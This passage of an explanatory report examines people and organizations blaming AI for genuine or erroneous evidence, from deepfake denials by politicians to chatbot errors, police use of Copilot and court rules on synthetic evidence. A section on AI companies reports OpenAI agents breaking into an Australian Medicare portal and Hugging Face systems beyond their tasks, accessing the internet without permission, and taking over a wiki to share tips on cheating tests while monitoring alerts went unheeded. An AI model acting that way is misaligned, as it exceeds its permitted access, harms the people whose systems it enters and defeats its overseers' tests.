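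AI was not the only reason people doubted the footage of Hemedti, as stories also spread about a twin, a body double and a humanoid robot. Hemedti's enemies were not trying to escape blame, so this is not a liar's dividend in the usual sense. Still, it is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a large share of an audience can doubt genuine footage. The difference between this case and Ardol's is most likely due to what listeners wanted. Ardol was asking people to excuse him, while many of those who heard that Hemedti was dead hated him.

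### Recordings that nobody has settled

In April 2023, the leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released his second audio clip within days. In it, the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, purportedly criticized his own party, the DMK, and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan responded with a video nearly five minutes long. ThePrint's *In Round 2 of PTR’s battle of viral audio clips* reports that he called the clip fabricated and cited three well-made deepfakes, of a BJP politician, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. He was using accurate information about deepfakes to make the public doubt a recording of himself, a tactic very like one Chesney and Citron had predicted five years earlier.

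The BJP suggested a forensic test. Rest of World, a technology news outlet, got expert opinions, in a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Reality Defender, a company that makes deepfake detectors, concluded that the second clip was likely authentic. It cited broken sentences with filler words, native pronunciation, and shifts in emotion that are hard for speech generators to imitate. Thiagarajan had meanwhile published his own analysis of the first clip, which attributed distortions in the sound to AI. Because it covered only that clip, it neither supports his denial of the second nor conflicts with Reality Defender's conclusion.

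The denial did not visibly protect Thiagarajan. In May 2023 the state's chief minister moved him from finance to information technology, though he stayed in the cabinet and the move may have had other causes.

Another DMK politician, A Raja, faced a similar situation in April 2026, about 20 days before a state election, when clips spread of a voice said to be his criticizing the party leadership and discussing an old corruption scandal. Raja called the audio fabricated and sent a legal notice to the YouTuber who had shared it, according to South First's *Criticism of Stalin, 2G scam remarks* (2026). Neither his denial nor the notice proves that the audio was fabricated. A legal notice makes a false denial riskier, since a lawsuit could lead to an expert examining the file, but it can also scare other people out of sharing a genuine recording, and most such threats probably never reach a judge.

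A leaked clip of almost ten minutes purportedly caught Farley Augustine, who leads Tobago's government, talking with Kamla Persad-Bissessar, then the opposition leader of Trinidad and Tobago. A male voice discusses money for two elections and an apparent plan to undermine contractors. Neither politician blamed AI; Augustine called the clip "foolishness" and Persad-Bissessar called it "fake news".

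The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian asked about AI anyway, and reported that two analysts thought the clip was most likely real. Only one of them, Steven Williams, a consultant in Barbados, seems to have tested it. He ran the file through three tools, none of which gave it more than a 5% likelihood of being AI-generated, and heard natural background noise and no abrupt cuts. He said this was not a forensic ruling. The second analyst, Travis Sookoo, mostly offered general advice, such as to be suspicious of a voice that sounds too perfect.

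A detector score of 5% does not mean a 95% chance that the recording is genuine. Williams also argued that a fake was unlikely because few AI tools have been trained on Caribbean accents. That is reasonable, but the detectors may not have been trained on them either, so they could mistake real Tobagonian speech for fake or fake speech for real. Deepfake detectors also should not be expected to identify a human impressionist.

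The Tobago case also complicates the comparison between blaming AI and plainly denying an allegation. If a politician says "fake news" and a newspaper responds by testing for AI, the public may think of deepfakes even if the politician never mentions them. A plain denial would then bring some of the benefit of blaming AI, and mentioning AI explicitly would add little.

### Macron and the images of riots

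In October 2026, cost-of-living protests in France turned into rioting and looting, and Trump claimed without evidence that Muslim migrants were to blame. President Emmanuel Macron replied that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that he did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

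Such images did exist. Two days before Macron spoke, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that a picture of protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags at the Eiffel Tower was AI-made (*Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower*, 2026). It based this on visual glitches and on SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. On the day of Macron's remarks, Full Fact reported that a second image, of a couple in their underwear whom rioters had supposedly attacked, was also AI-made (*Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI*, 2026).

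Macron's general point was therefore true, and he did not deny that riots had taken place. He was mainly rejecting a story about who the rioters were. Alfonso Dastis, the Spanish foreign minister, by contrast, talked about fake photos when his own government was accused of the violence in the real ones. But neither man specified which images he meant, so nobody can check their claims, and a viewer who has heard them may wrongly dismiss genuine footage of a burning shop. A reporter can fix this by asking which image the speaker means. An answer gives fact-checkers something to examine, and a refusal is slightly informative too.

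### True denials

True denials often sound much like false ones. In March 2025, a clip circulated in which a voice like Vice President JD Vance's complained about Elon Musk. Vance's spokesman correctly called it fake. In July 2025, a camera at a Coldplay concert caught the chief executive of Astronomer, a software company, with his arms around a colleague, and an apology in his name soon spread online. Astronomer correctly said that he had made no statement. The company did not dispute the real concert video from the same week, which probably made its denial easier to believe.

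These cases give little support to the idea that true denials can be recognized by their detail. Vance's spokesman issued a denial of only a sentence or two, while Thiagarajan produced a five-minute video and a technical analysis, and Trump said the windows weighed 600 pounds each.

In Sudan, Obai Alsadig used AI to make a recording of Hemedti and several civilian politicians planning a coup. Alsadig told African Arguments that the recording was sarcastic and that he wanted to show the public how easy such fakes are to make. Journalists and the national television channel then shared it as real. A Sudanese politician who wants to disown a genuine recording can now truthfully cite this episode. Companies can likewise cite the AI-made documents used in a recent hoax about a food-delivery firm.

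### Why a company might not blame AI

In these cases, politicians, their supporters and one nominee's lawyer made false or doubtful claims that evidence was fake. In the best-known corporate example, Tesla's lawyers suggested in court that recordings of Elon Musk could be deepfakes. A food company's handling of a leaked recording shows some reasons why a business might not make such a claim outside court.

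In November 2025, Robert Garza, a former cybersecurity analyst at Campbell's, sued the company, saying it had fired him for reporting Martin Bally, a vice president. Garza had secretly recorded a meeting with Bally a year earlier. According to the lawsuit, Bally said Campbell's made food for "poor people" with meat that "came from a 3D printer", and insulted Indian colleagues.

Campbell's could have blamed AI with some plausibility. The recording came from an opponent in a lawsuit, it was a year old, and the company said it had not known of it until November 20. Instead, its first statement, on November 25, called the comments "unacceptable" if Bally had really made them (Redmond, 2025, *Campbell's IT exec on leave for alleged 'poor people' remark*). A day later, the company said that it had reviewed the recording and believed the voice was Bally's (Campbell's, 2025, *Updated company statement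 on the Garza Lawsuit*). It apologized and said that Bally no longer worked there.

A false denial would have been legally risky for Campbell's. In a lawsuit, Garza's lawyers could have demanded to examine the file and question Bally under oath. American investors can also sue a listed company, such as Campbell's, that misleads them about something important. A politician who lies to voters about a recording usually faces neither risk.

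Employees can also contradict a company's claim that a recording is AI-made. Many people at Campbell's presumably knew Bally's voice, and any of them could have called a reporter. Politicians face the same risk, and two members of the chat in Ingrassia's case confirmed it was real. But a large company has far more potential witnesses, including employees it has fired, and does not control all of them.

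Campbell's could also fire the man on the recording, which Ardol and Thiagarajan could not do. It also had to protect its true denial of what he said about its food. The company called those remarks "patently absurd" and said that its chicken came from suppliers approved by the US Department of Agriculture. Florida's attorney general had just announced an investigation into the quality of its products. If Campbell's had first claimed that the recording was a deepfake and then retracted the claim, fewer people would have believed what it said about its chicken.

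None of this shows that companies rarely call genuine leaks AI-made. Companies, police forces and government agencies often hold the only authoritative copy of a disputed email or report. If one of them calls a leaked document forged, outsiders may have no original to compare it with. The arguments about legal risk and employees should also be weaker for a document that few people have seen.

A company may not need to claim falsely that evidence is AI-made. It can say that it cannot verify the evidence, much as Ingrassia's lawyer did, and let the audience suspect AI. This is honest while an investigation is under way. Campbell's used conditional wording ("if") for about a day before addressing whether the recording was real. Another company could keep up such wording for months and get most of the benefit of a false denial without saying anything a court or journalist could prove false.

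### How often people do it, and whether it works

Measuring how often guilty people blame AI would require a list of genuine damaging recordings and documents, including those nobody disputed. News reports are a poor source for this list because an accusation of AI forgery is itself newsworthy. A politician who blames AI over a minor clip may get more coverage than one who simply says it isn't true. The White House video, for example, would have been a minor story about a trash bag if Trump had agreed with his staff that it was real. This coverage could make the tactic look more common than it is, while false claims of forgery that are never exposed would make it look rarer, and it is impossible to tell from news reports which effect is larger.

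The outcomes of these cases also do not show whether admitting an allegation works better than denying it. In the same month that Ingrassia withdrew, Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general of Virginia, was criticized for texts from 2022 saying that a Republican politician should get "two bullets to head". The Star reports that Jones apologized and did not dispute the messages. He won the election in November. Jim Fouts, the Michigan mayor, denied everything and also won. The cases are hard to compare because Ingrassia needed the votes of senators, while Jones and Fouts needed those of the public, and the offense, the evidence and the party loyalties were different in each case.

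It is unclear what counts as a successful denial. A denial might persuade the public, only give supporters something to say, or delay a story for the two days that matter before a vote. Ardol's case has the best data on these outcomes, but the data cover only whether the public was persuaded. They also include no comparison with a plain denial, which the 96 commenters who rejected Ardol's claim about AI might have rejected just as firmly, or more so.

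## Cases in which an organization blamed its own AI tool

When an organization blames its own AI tool, the error is usually real, and the tool often did make it. It is doubtful, though, that the tool is responsible rather than the people who chose and supervised it. For each case, it therefore helps to ask separately whether AI produced the error, who should have caught it, and whether outside scrutiny supported the organization's explanation. Nobody has shown that any of the organizations below blamed AI for something it played no part in.

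### Chatbots that told customers the wrong policy

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. A chatbot there said that customers who had already traveled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36, applied in time and got no refund, even though an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

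In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and the case is best known for that idea. Taken literally, Air Canada's argument would also have excused it from liability for anything its human staff told customers, so it wasn't specific to AI.

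Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

The error may not have come from AI in the modern sense. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been repeating a script that an employee wrote. How it worked made no difference to the result, because Rivers asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.

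The airline's silence did hurt its case on what the bereavement fare would have been. It was best placed to show the fare but offered no evidence, so Rivers inferred that it had none that would help and accepted Moffatt's figure. A company that blames an AI tool but withholds the logs could face the same inference.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them asked why, a support reply signed "Sam" said that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was a chatbot, and there was no such policy. After other customers complained online and some canceled, Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologized, blamed the bot, and said that the company would label its AI replies.

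Truell's explanation was probably true, since chatbots do invent plausible rules and the company immediately confirmed that customers could use several machines. But outsiders mostly had to take the company's word for it, and a company that had tried an unpopular restriction and dropped it after complaints could have given the same explanation. The bot's logs might have settled the question, but few customers had a reason to demand them once they knew they could use several machines. Either way, the company had chosen to let a bot answer customers under a human name.

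### Official reports with invented facts

Deloitte Australia apparently never blamed AI in public, though it seems an obvious example of a firm that did. In July 2025 it completed a report for the Australian government reviewing the framework for penalizing jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to Malay Mail (2025), the report contained a made-up reference to a court decision and cited nonexistent reports by professors at Lund University and the University of Sydney.

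A welfare academic spotted errors and told a journalist, who contacted the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). Emails released by DEWR show that a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day.

Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. It also corrected the report and updated an appendix to disclose that part of the work had involved tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* notes that Deloitte did not say AI had caused the errors. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes" and did not mention AI.

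AI very probably invented the references. Deloitte's team was using a language model, and attributing nonexistent works to real academics is a typical hallucination. But this is an inference, and a careless or dishonest consultant could also have made them up. Either way, somebody at Deloitte should have looked up the references before sending the report, and the department could have looked them up before publishing it. According to People Matters, Senator Deborah O'Neill said that Deloitte had "a human intelligence problem".

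A firm that sells expert judgment would probably gain little by saying that a program had made up its sources. Deloitte would also have taken a risk by exaggerating the program's role, because its client, the department, may have held some of the logs. According to the appendix, the department had licensed the tools and hosted them on its own cloud account.

The first corrected version, from September 2025, contained what DEWR (2025) called "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Both DEWR and Deloitte maintained in October 2025 that the recommendations were unaffected. DEWR replaced the corrected version in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026).

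West Midlands Police blamed AI only after denying that they had used it. The force recommended excluding fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from its match against Aston Villa in Birmingham in November 2025. The city's safety advisory group agreed on October 16. In a report for another meeting on October 24, police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

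On December 1 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. When he returned on January 6, 2026, he told them, "We do not use AI", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He attributed the mistake to one person who had found nothing in the police's football database and then searched Google. When the chair asked whether this meant Google's AI function, Guildford said he had been told that it was just a Google search.

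Six days later, Guildford apologized to the committee in a letter quoted by Sky Sports and attributed the "erroneous result" to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Someone in the force had also told police inspectors about Copilot and called the match "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary.

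The explanation holds up for the match, but it covers only part of what was wrong with the report. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies. One was the claim that Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. Guildford described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption", so a person seems to have made that error. The report also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

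The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that Copilot had also produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam, though it does not trace every claim to its source. Both Cooke and the committee concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police. Officers who expect trouble from a group of fans are less likely to check a program's false claim when it fits that expectation. The committee found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

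The invented match also cannot explain the original ban, because it appeared in the report eight days after the advisory group's decision. AI may still have influenced that decision, since a police letter of October 10 contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. A reader told only that "AI made up a football match" would misunderstand what went wrong.

The committee concluded that Guildford had not deliberately misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on January 6. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force was still considering whether to allow the use of AI at the time and had not authorized it.

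In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure that anyone checked the report properly. The watchdog has not reached any findings.

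The force first said the mistake came from an employee's ordinary search, then said the employee had used AI. Comparing reactions to the two explanations would be close to an ideal way to measure what blaming AI adds to an admission, except that police had already given MPs wrong information twice before they mentioned Copilot, and much of the criticism was about that.

### AI companies and their own agents

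Air Canada and the police might have been able to blame a supplier, but an AI company that blames its own system often both built and ran it.

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, while researching medical spending. It retrieved both public and nonpublic data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this date in a timeline based on documents the government tabled in parliament. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to July 18. The tabled documents are probably the better source.

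OpenAI accepted that its system was at fault, saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the model reached personal information, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But it sent this message to an inbox for public tip-offs on September 10, 83 days after the breach and about a month after its own security team had documented the incident.

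The government accepted that OpenAI had not intended the breach, but did not treat this as an excuse. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable" and said, "It wasn’t asked to. That’s our concern here." A company that says its agent acted against its intentions confirms one of the main fears about such agents. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

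OpenAI was running the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, so it was the obvious party to catch the problem. The government had also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said the inquiry would examine why. Services Australia then took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email. These failures of supervision would matter just as much if a human employee of OpenAI had broken in.

It is less clear whether outsiders have fully checked OpenAI's account. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, almost two weeks after the email. Albanese was also cautious, saying in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

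In July 2026 the AI startup Hugging Face said it had detected an intrusion into its systems and suspected an AI agent. It learned only later that the agent was OpenAI's, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI said that two of its models had carried out the attack during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

In a later technical report, OpenAI repeated that the behavior was unintended but admitted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one such signal on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. In a letter to OpenAI,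 the US congressman Greg Casar cites another alert on July 5, after which testing also continued.

OpenAI calls such behavior "misalignment", meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It applied the word again in September to agents that had taken over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI did not say in that statement when it had learned of the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The word may well be accurate, but it describes only what the system did, not what the company knew or when it told the people affected.

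### True and false statements by chatbots

An organization could also dismiss an accurate chatbot statement about itself as a hallucination. Firm examples are hard to find, perhaps mainly because such dismissals would rarely become public. A chatbot usually gives its answer to one user, and the organization might deny it in a private reply to that user. A journalist would normally cite the records behind the allegation instead of the chatbot.

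Some people correctly blame a chatbot for damaging errors about them. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, learned that ChatGPT was generating false statements that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood had worked for the subsidiary, but he had reported the bribery and was never charged. He threatened to sue OpenAI but did not take the case to court.

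A hasty check might have made Hood look guilty, since a search for his name would have connected him to the scandal, but the court records show that the claim about him was false. In the West Midlands case, too, anyone could look at a list of past fixtures and confirm that the match was invented.

### Why blaming a tool protects less

An organization that blames its own AI tool can at best replace an accusation of dishonesty with one of carelessness, because it has still misled a customer, submitted a false report or broken into a website. A successful claim of forgery, by contrast, can clear the accused completely.

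Blaming the tool can still help an organization a lot. At the January hearing, the committee's chair suggested that West Midlands Police had looked for a reason to justify the ban. An invented match is less sinister if it came from Copilot than if an officer made it up. But the explanation raises the question of why nobody checked, which the organization has to answer by naming a person or a process.

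In TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney says, "Software is not a legal person." But according to TNW, there is little settled law on which of the people and companies involved is liable when an agent causes harm. The user, the agent's developers, the company that supplied the model and the owner of a badly secured website could all blame one another. Blaming a tool may therefore work better when several organizations share control of it than it did for Air Canada, which was held responsible for its own website.

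An investigator can also check a claim about a tool against the tool's logs, whereas a disputed recording may have no surviving original. Lying about a tool is therefore risky if somebody can get the logs. Police inspectors could interview staff and obtain about 200 documents from the force and other bodies. Moffatt had none of those powers, and won largely because of a screenshot. A customer who heard the same wrong advice from a voice assistant and did not record it would have much less to show a tribunal.

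A dishonest organization would probably do best to blame AI for more errors than the AI made. If a program generated one false claim in a report and employees exaggerated five others, the organization can truthfully admit to the AI error and let people assume that AI caused the rest. An investigator could not detect this from logs showing that staff used the program, and would have to trace each false claim to its source, as Cooke partly did.

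The known cases may also make the excuse look weaker than it is, because customers who accept an apology and a coupon after a chatbot's mistake do not appear in published decisions. Air Canada told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it. The cases cannot show whether the public blames an organization less for an AI's mistake than for an employee's, which requires experiments.

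## Court records: what happens when the claim has to be supported

Someone who tells reporters that a recording is AI-generated rarely has to support the claim. But in a lawsuit, the other side can demand a sworn answer, a judge can order witnesses to testify, and a lawyer who makes a frivolous argument risks a penalty. In the best-documented corporate case, Tesla's lawyers wrote that recordings of Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and about a month later told the court that Tesla could admit they were authentic.

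### Huang v. Tesla

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but Tesla tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road. The car left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 miles per hour, killing Huang. Evidence indicated that he was playing a video game on his phone, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). His family sued in 2019, arguing that Tesla had exaggerated Autopilot's abilities and so led owners to believe they didn't have to stay vigilant.

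Musk's public statements were important to that argument. At a conference in 2016, he said that two Tesla models "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person". The family also cited a TED Talk and a test drive with Gayle King of CBS. In August 2022, its lawyers sent Tesla requests for admission, written statements that the other side must admit or deny unless it explains why it can't. Tesla replied that it could not verify outside media "without unreasonable burden or expense". In a motion reproduced in Miller's *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Motion*, the family's lawyers answered that Musk could authenticate his own words.

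Judge Evette Pennypacker at first excused Musk from testifying, provided that Tesla answered the family's questions in writing (Bloomberg's *Musk Spared From Testifying — for Now — in Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2023)). Tesla then consulted Musk, who said he had no notes and could not recall the details. In its new answer, the company said it did "not expect the file has been altered or manipulated" but could not authenticate it.

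In a filing on April 20, 2023, Tesla (2023) defended that answer by pointing to deepfakes. Its lawyers wrote that Musk was the subject of many and that anyone could find instructions by searching for "Elon Musk deepfake generator". They described a fake TED Talk in which Musk seemed to discuss cryptocurrency, and noted that some of the statements in the lawsuit supposedly came from a TED Talk too. They argued that if people could fake whole interviews, they could also fake single words or phrases.

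Tesla argued from the base rate of fakes, but it used the wrong base rate. Fake cryptocurrency videos are weak evidence that a recording of a conference interview is fake when the interview was held in front of an audience and the recording had been on YouTube for nearly seven years. Tesla had a better argument, because the family's lawyers had sent it only the audio and video files and repeatedly refused to say where they had found them.

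Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling", mainly because it would protect anyone famous enough to attract forgers. Such people could say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake", as quoted in Michigan Public's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* (2023). She ordered Musk to give a deposition (testimony under oath before the trial), partly because written questions had already failed. The three-hour video deposition would cover only whether he had appeared in the recordings and made the statements.

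At the hearing, Tesla's lawyer Tom Branigan said the company had not meant to suggest that the videos were deepfakes. It had raised the issue "because we’re living in a world today where these things exist" (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety*). Pennypacker refused to sanction Tesla, finding that it had made efforts to respond. She also ordered the family to identify its sources.

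The family gave Tesla the web addresses on May 12, except for one source that it wanted to reveal only to the judge. Ten days later Tesla (2023) told the court that it had compared the files with the online versions and could now admit the recordings were authentic, so Musk no longer needed to testify. This fits poorly with a serious worry about deepfakes, because matching a file to an online video doesn't show that the video is real. A match would be good evidence, though, if the address belonged to the broadcaster or the conference organizer, and it is reasonable not to vouch for a file of unknown origin.

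On June 22, Tesla withdrew its request to block the deposition, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023). The order gives no reason for the withdrawal and does not record whether Musk testified. In April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum.

The family waited nine months for Tesla to confirm public statements by its own chief executive. The possibility of deepfakes explains only part of the delay, because Tesla had also objected that the statements were irrelevant. But Tesla faced no penalty for raising that possibility. Its lawyers pointed out that California law does not let a judge force a party to admit a fact just because it is obviously true. The usual remedy is for the other side to recover the cost of proving the fact at trial, which it cannot do if the case settles first.

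### Criminal defendants

Defendants in criminal cases have more reason to try this argument, since they only need to create a reasonable doubt, not prove that a video is fake. The lawyer for Guy Reffitt, the first person to stand trial over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, suggested that some of the evidence might be deepfaked. The jury also heard from Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded his father talking about that day, so the prosecution did not depend on footage from strangers. The jury convicted Reffitt on every count in March 2022. Lawyers for another January 6 defendant cited a deepfake of Barack Obama as a reason to doubt footage taken from YouTube, and that defendant was also found guilty. Riana Pfefferkorn, then a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that such arguments looked like "Hail Mary passes".

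*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a harder case before the Iowa Supreme Court, *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it and could not trace the file's history. But she recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to let the jury see the video. The defense had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

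A forger with enough photographs could perhaps have reproduced the room and the tattoo, so the woman's testimony is weaker proof than the original file would have been. The court left the jury to weigh that possibility. If it had required a traceable file, an abuser could have kept a genuine video out of court by destroying the phone.

An Ontario judge took a similar view in *R. v. Medow* (2025), accepting that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejecting unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that new guidance for Canadian judges cites the case. The guidance advises judges not to accept such a claim merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration.

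Tesla and the defendants in *Amyda* and *Medow* all lacked evidence about the specific recordings they challenged. Their failures suggest that merely mentioning deepfakes does badly in court. A liar who hires an expert to find suspicious details in a genuine file might do better.

### What Rule 901 requires

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many US states have copied closely, the party offering a recording must authenticate it by producing evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what they say it is. A witness who was present or someone who recognizes the speaker's voice can do this. Distinctive details and circumstances can also be enough, as they were under Iowa's version of the rule.

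This is a low threshold. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. A judge who thought a recording had a 40% chance of being real might still have to admit it. The opponent doesn't have to show anything before the judge rules, and can still argue to the jury that the recording is fake.

The rule therefore makes it hard for a liar to keep a genuine recording from the jury, but the liar can still try to persuade jurors that it is fake. Pfefferkorn worries that jurors who hear often enough about deepfakes will expect technical proof for every recording. The low threshold also helps people who submit forgeries. In a forthcoming law review article, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the federal rules depend on an unstated assumption that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell real media from synthetic media well enough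 for the process to work (Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026)).

### Forged evidence presented as real

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, self-represented plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face barely moved, the footage had odd cuts, and her mannerisms seemed to repeat. Kolakowski concluded the video was a deepfake of a real person and dismissed the case in September 2025. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, call the video "incredibly primitive" by current standards and say anyone with a cheap subscription could now make a better one in moments. A judge who looked for the same signs today would probably miss a good forgery.

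Some forgeries have done harm before anyone tested them. A woman in Florida spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her, and prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. In Texas, an informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

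The Florida woman and the Texas defendant had good reason to say that the evidence against them was fake, and neither would have had the original file. If judges dismissed every such challenge as a dishonest tactic, people like them would suffer most. Penalties are also uneven, since the plaintiffs in *Mendones* lost their whole case for submitting a fake, while Tesla cast doubt on real recordings and lost only a motion. That may be fair, because Tesla never said the recordings were forged, but it gives lawyers little reason to avoid raising vague doubts.

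### Proposed rules on AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has considered adding a Rule 901(c) for deepfake disputes. Under its working draft, a party who says AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a jury to find that it did. If that party succeeds, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

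Tesla would have failed at the first step, because it had no evidence of fabrication and did not expect to find any. The defendant in *Amyda* would have failed too. But someone whose opponent really has forged a recording must take the same step, and may be unable to afford an expert. The second step could exclude a genuine recording from an anonymous source, if the challenger finds an expert willing to call it suspicious.

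A wealthy challenger could improve the odds of getting genuine evidence flagged as fake by trying several detectors. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* tested five detection methods on 200 genuine photographs. Of these, 56 were flagged as AI-made by at least one method, but only four by two or more. A court that accepted any single alert as evidence of fabrication would let a liar past the first step for 28% of these photographs, compared with 2% if it required two alerts. The rates for audio and video could be quite different.

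The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced. Law360 gives the example of a program's analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. Such an analysis, if offered without an expert witness, would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule wouldn't cover disputes over whether a recording is a deepfake, though it might apply to a detector's score offered as proof.

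Neither proposal was in force in late 2026. By May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on a deepfake amendment at each of its previous six meetings (*Meeting Agenda* (2026)). Rule 707 got further and drew more than 70 written comments. In June the committee's parent body declined to act on it and sent it back for study alongside the deepfake question, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, and the committee planned a small conference on it for the fall (LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)).

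In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Waiting has some merit because the existing rules were enough to defeat the unsupported claims in *Amyda* and *Huang*, but they seem less adequate against good forgeries.

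### Synthetic doubt and the cost of a challenge

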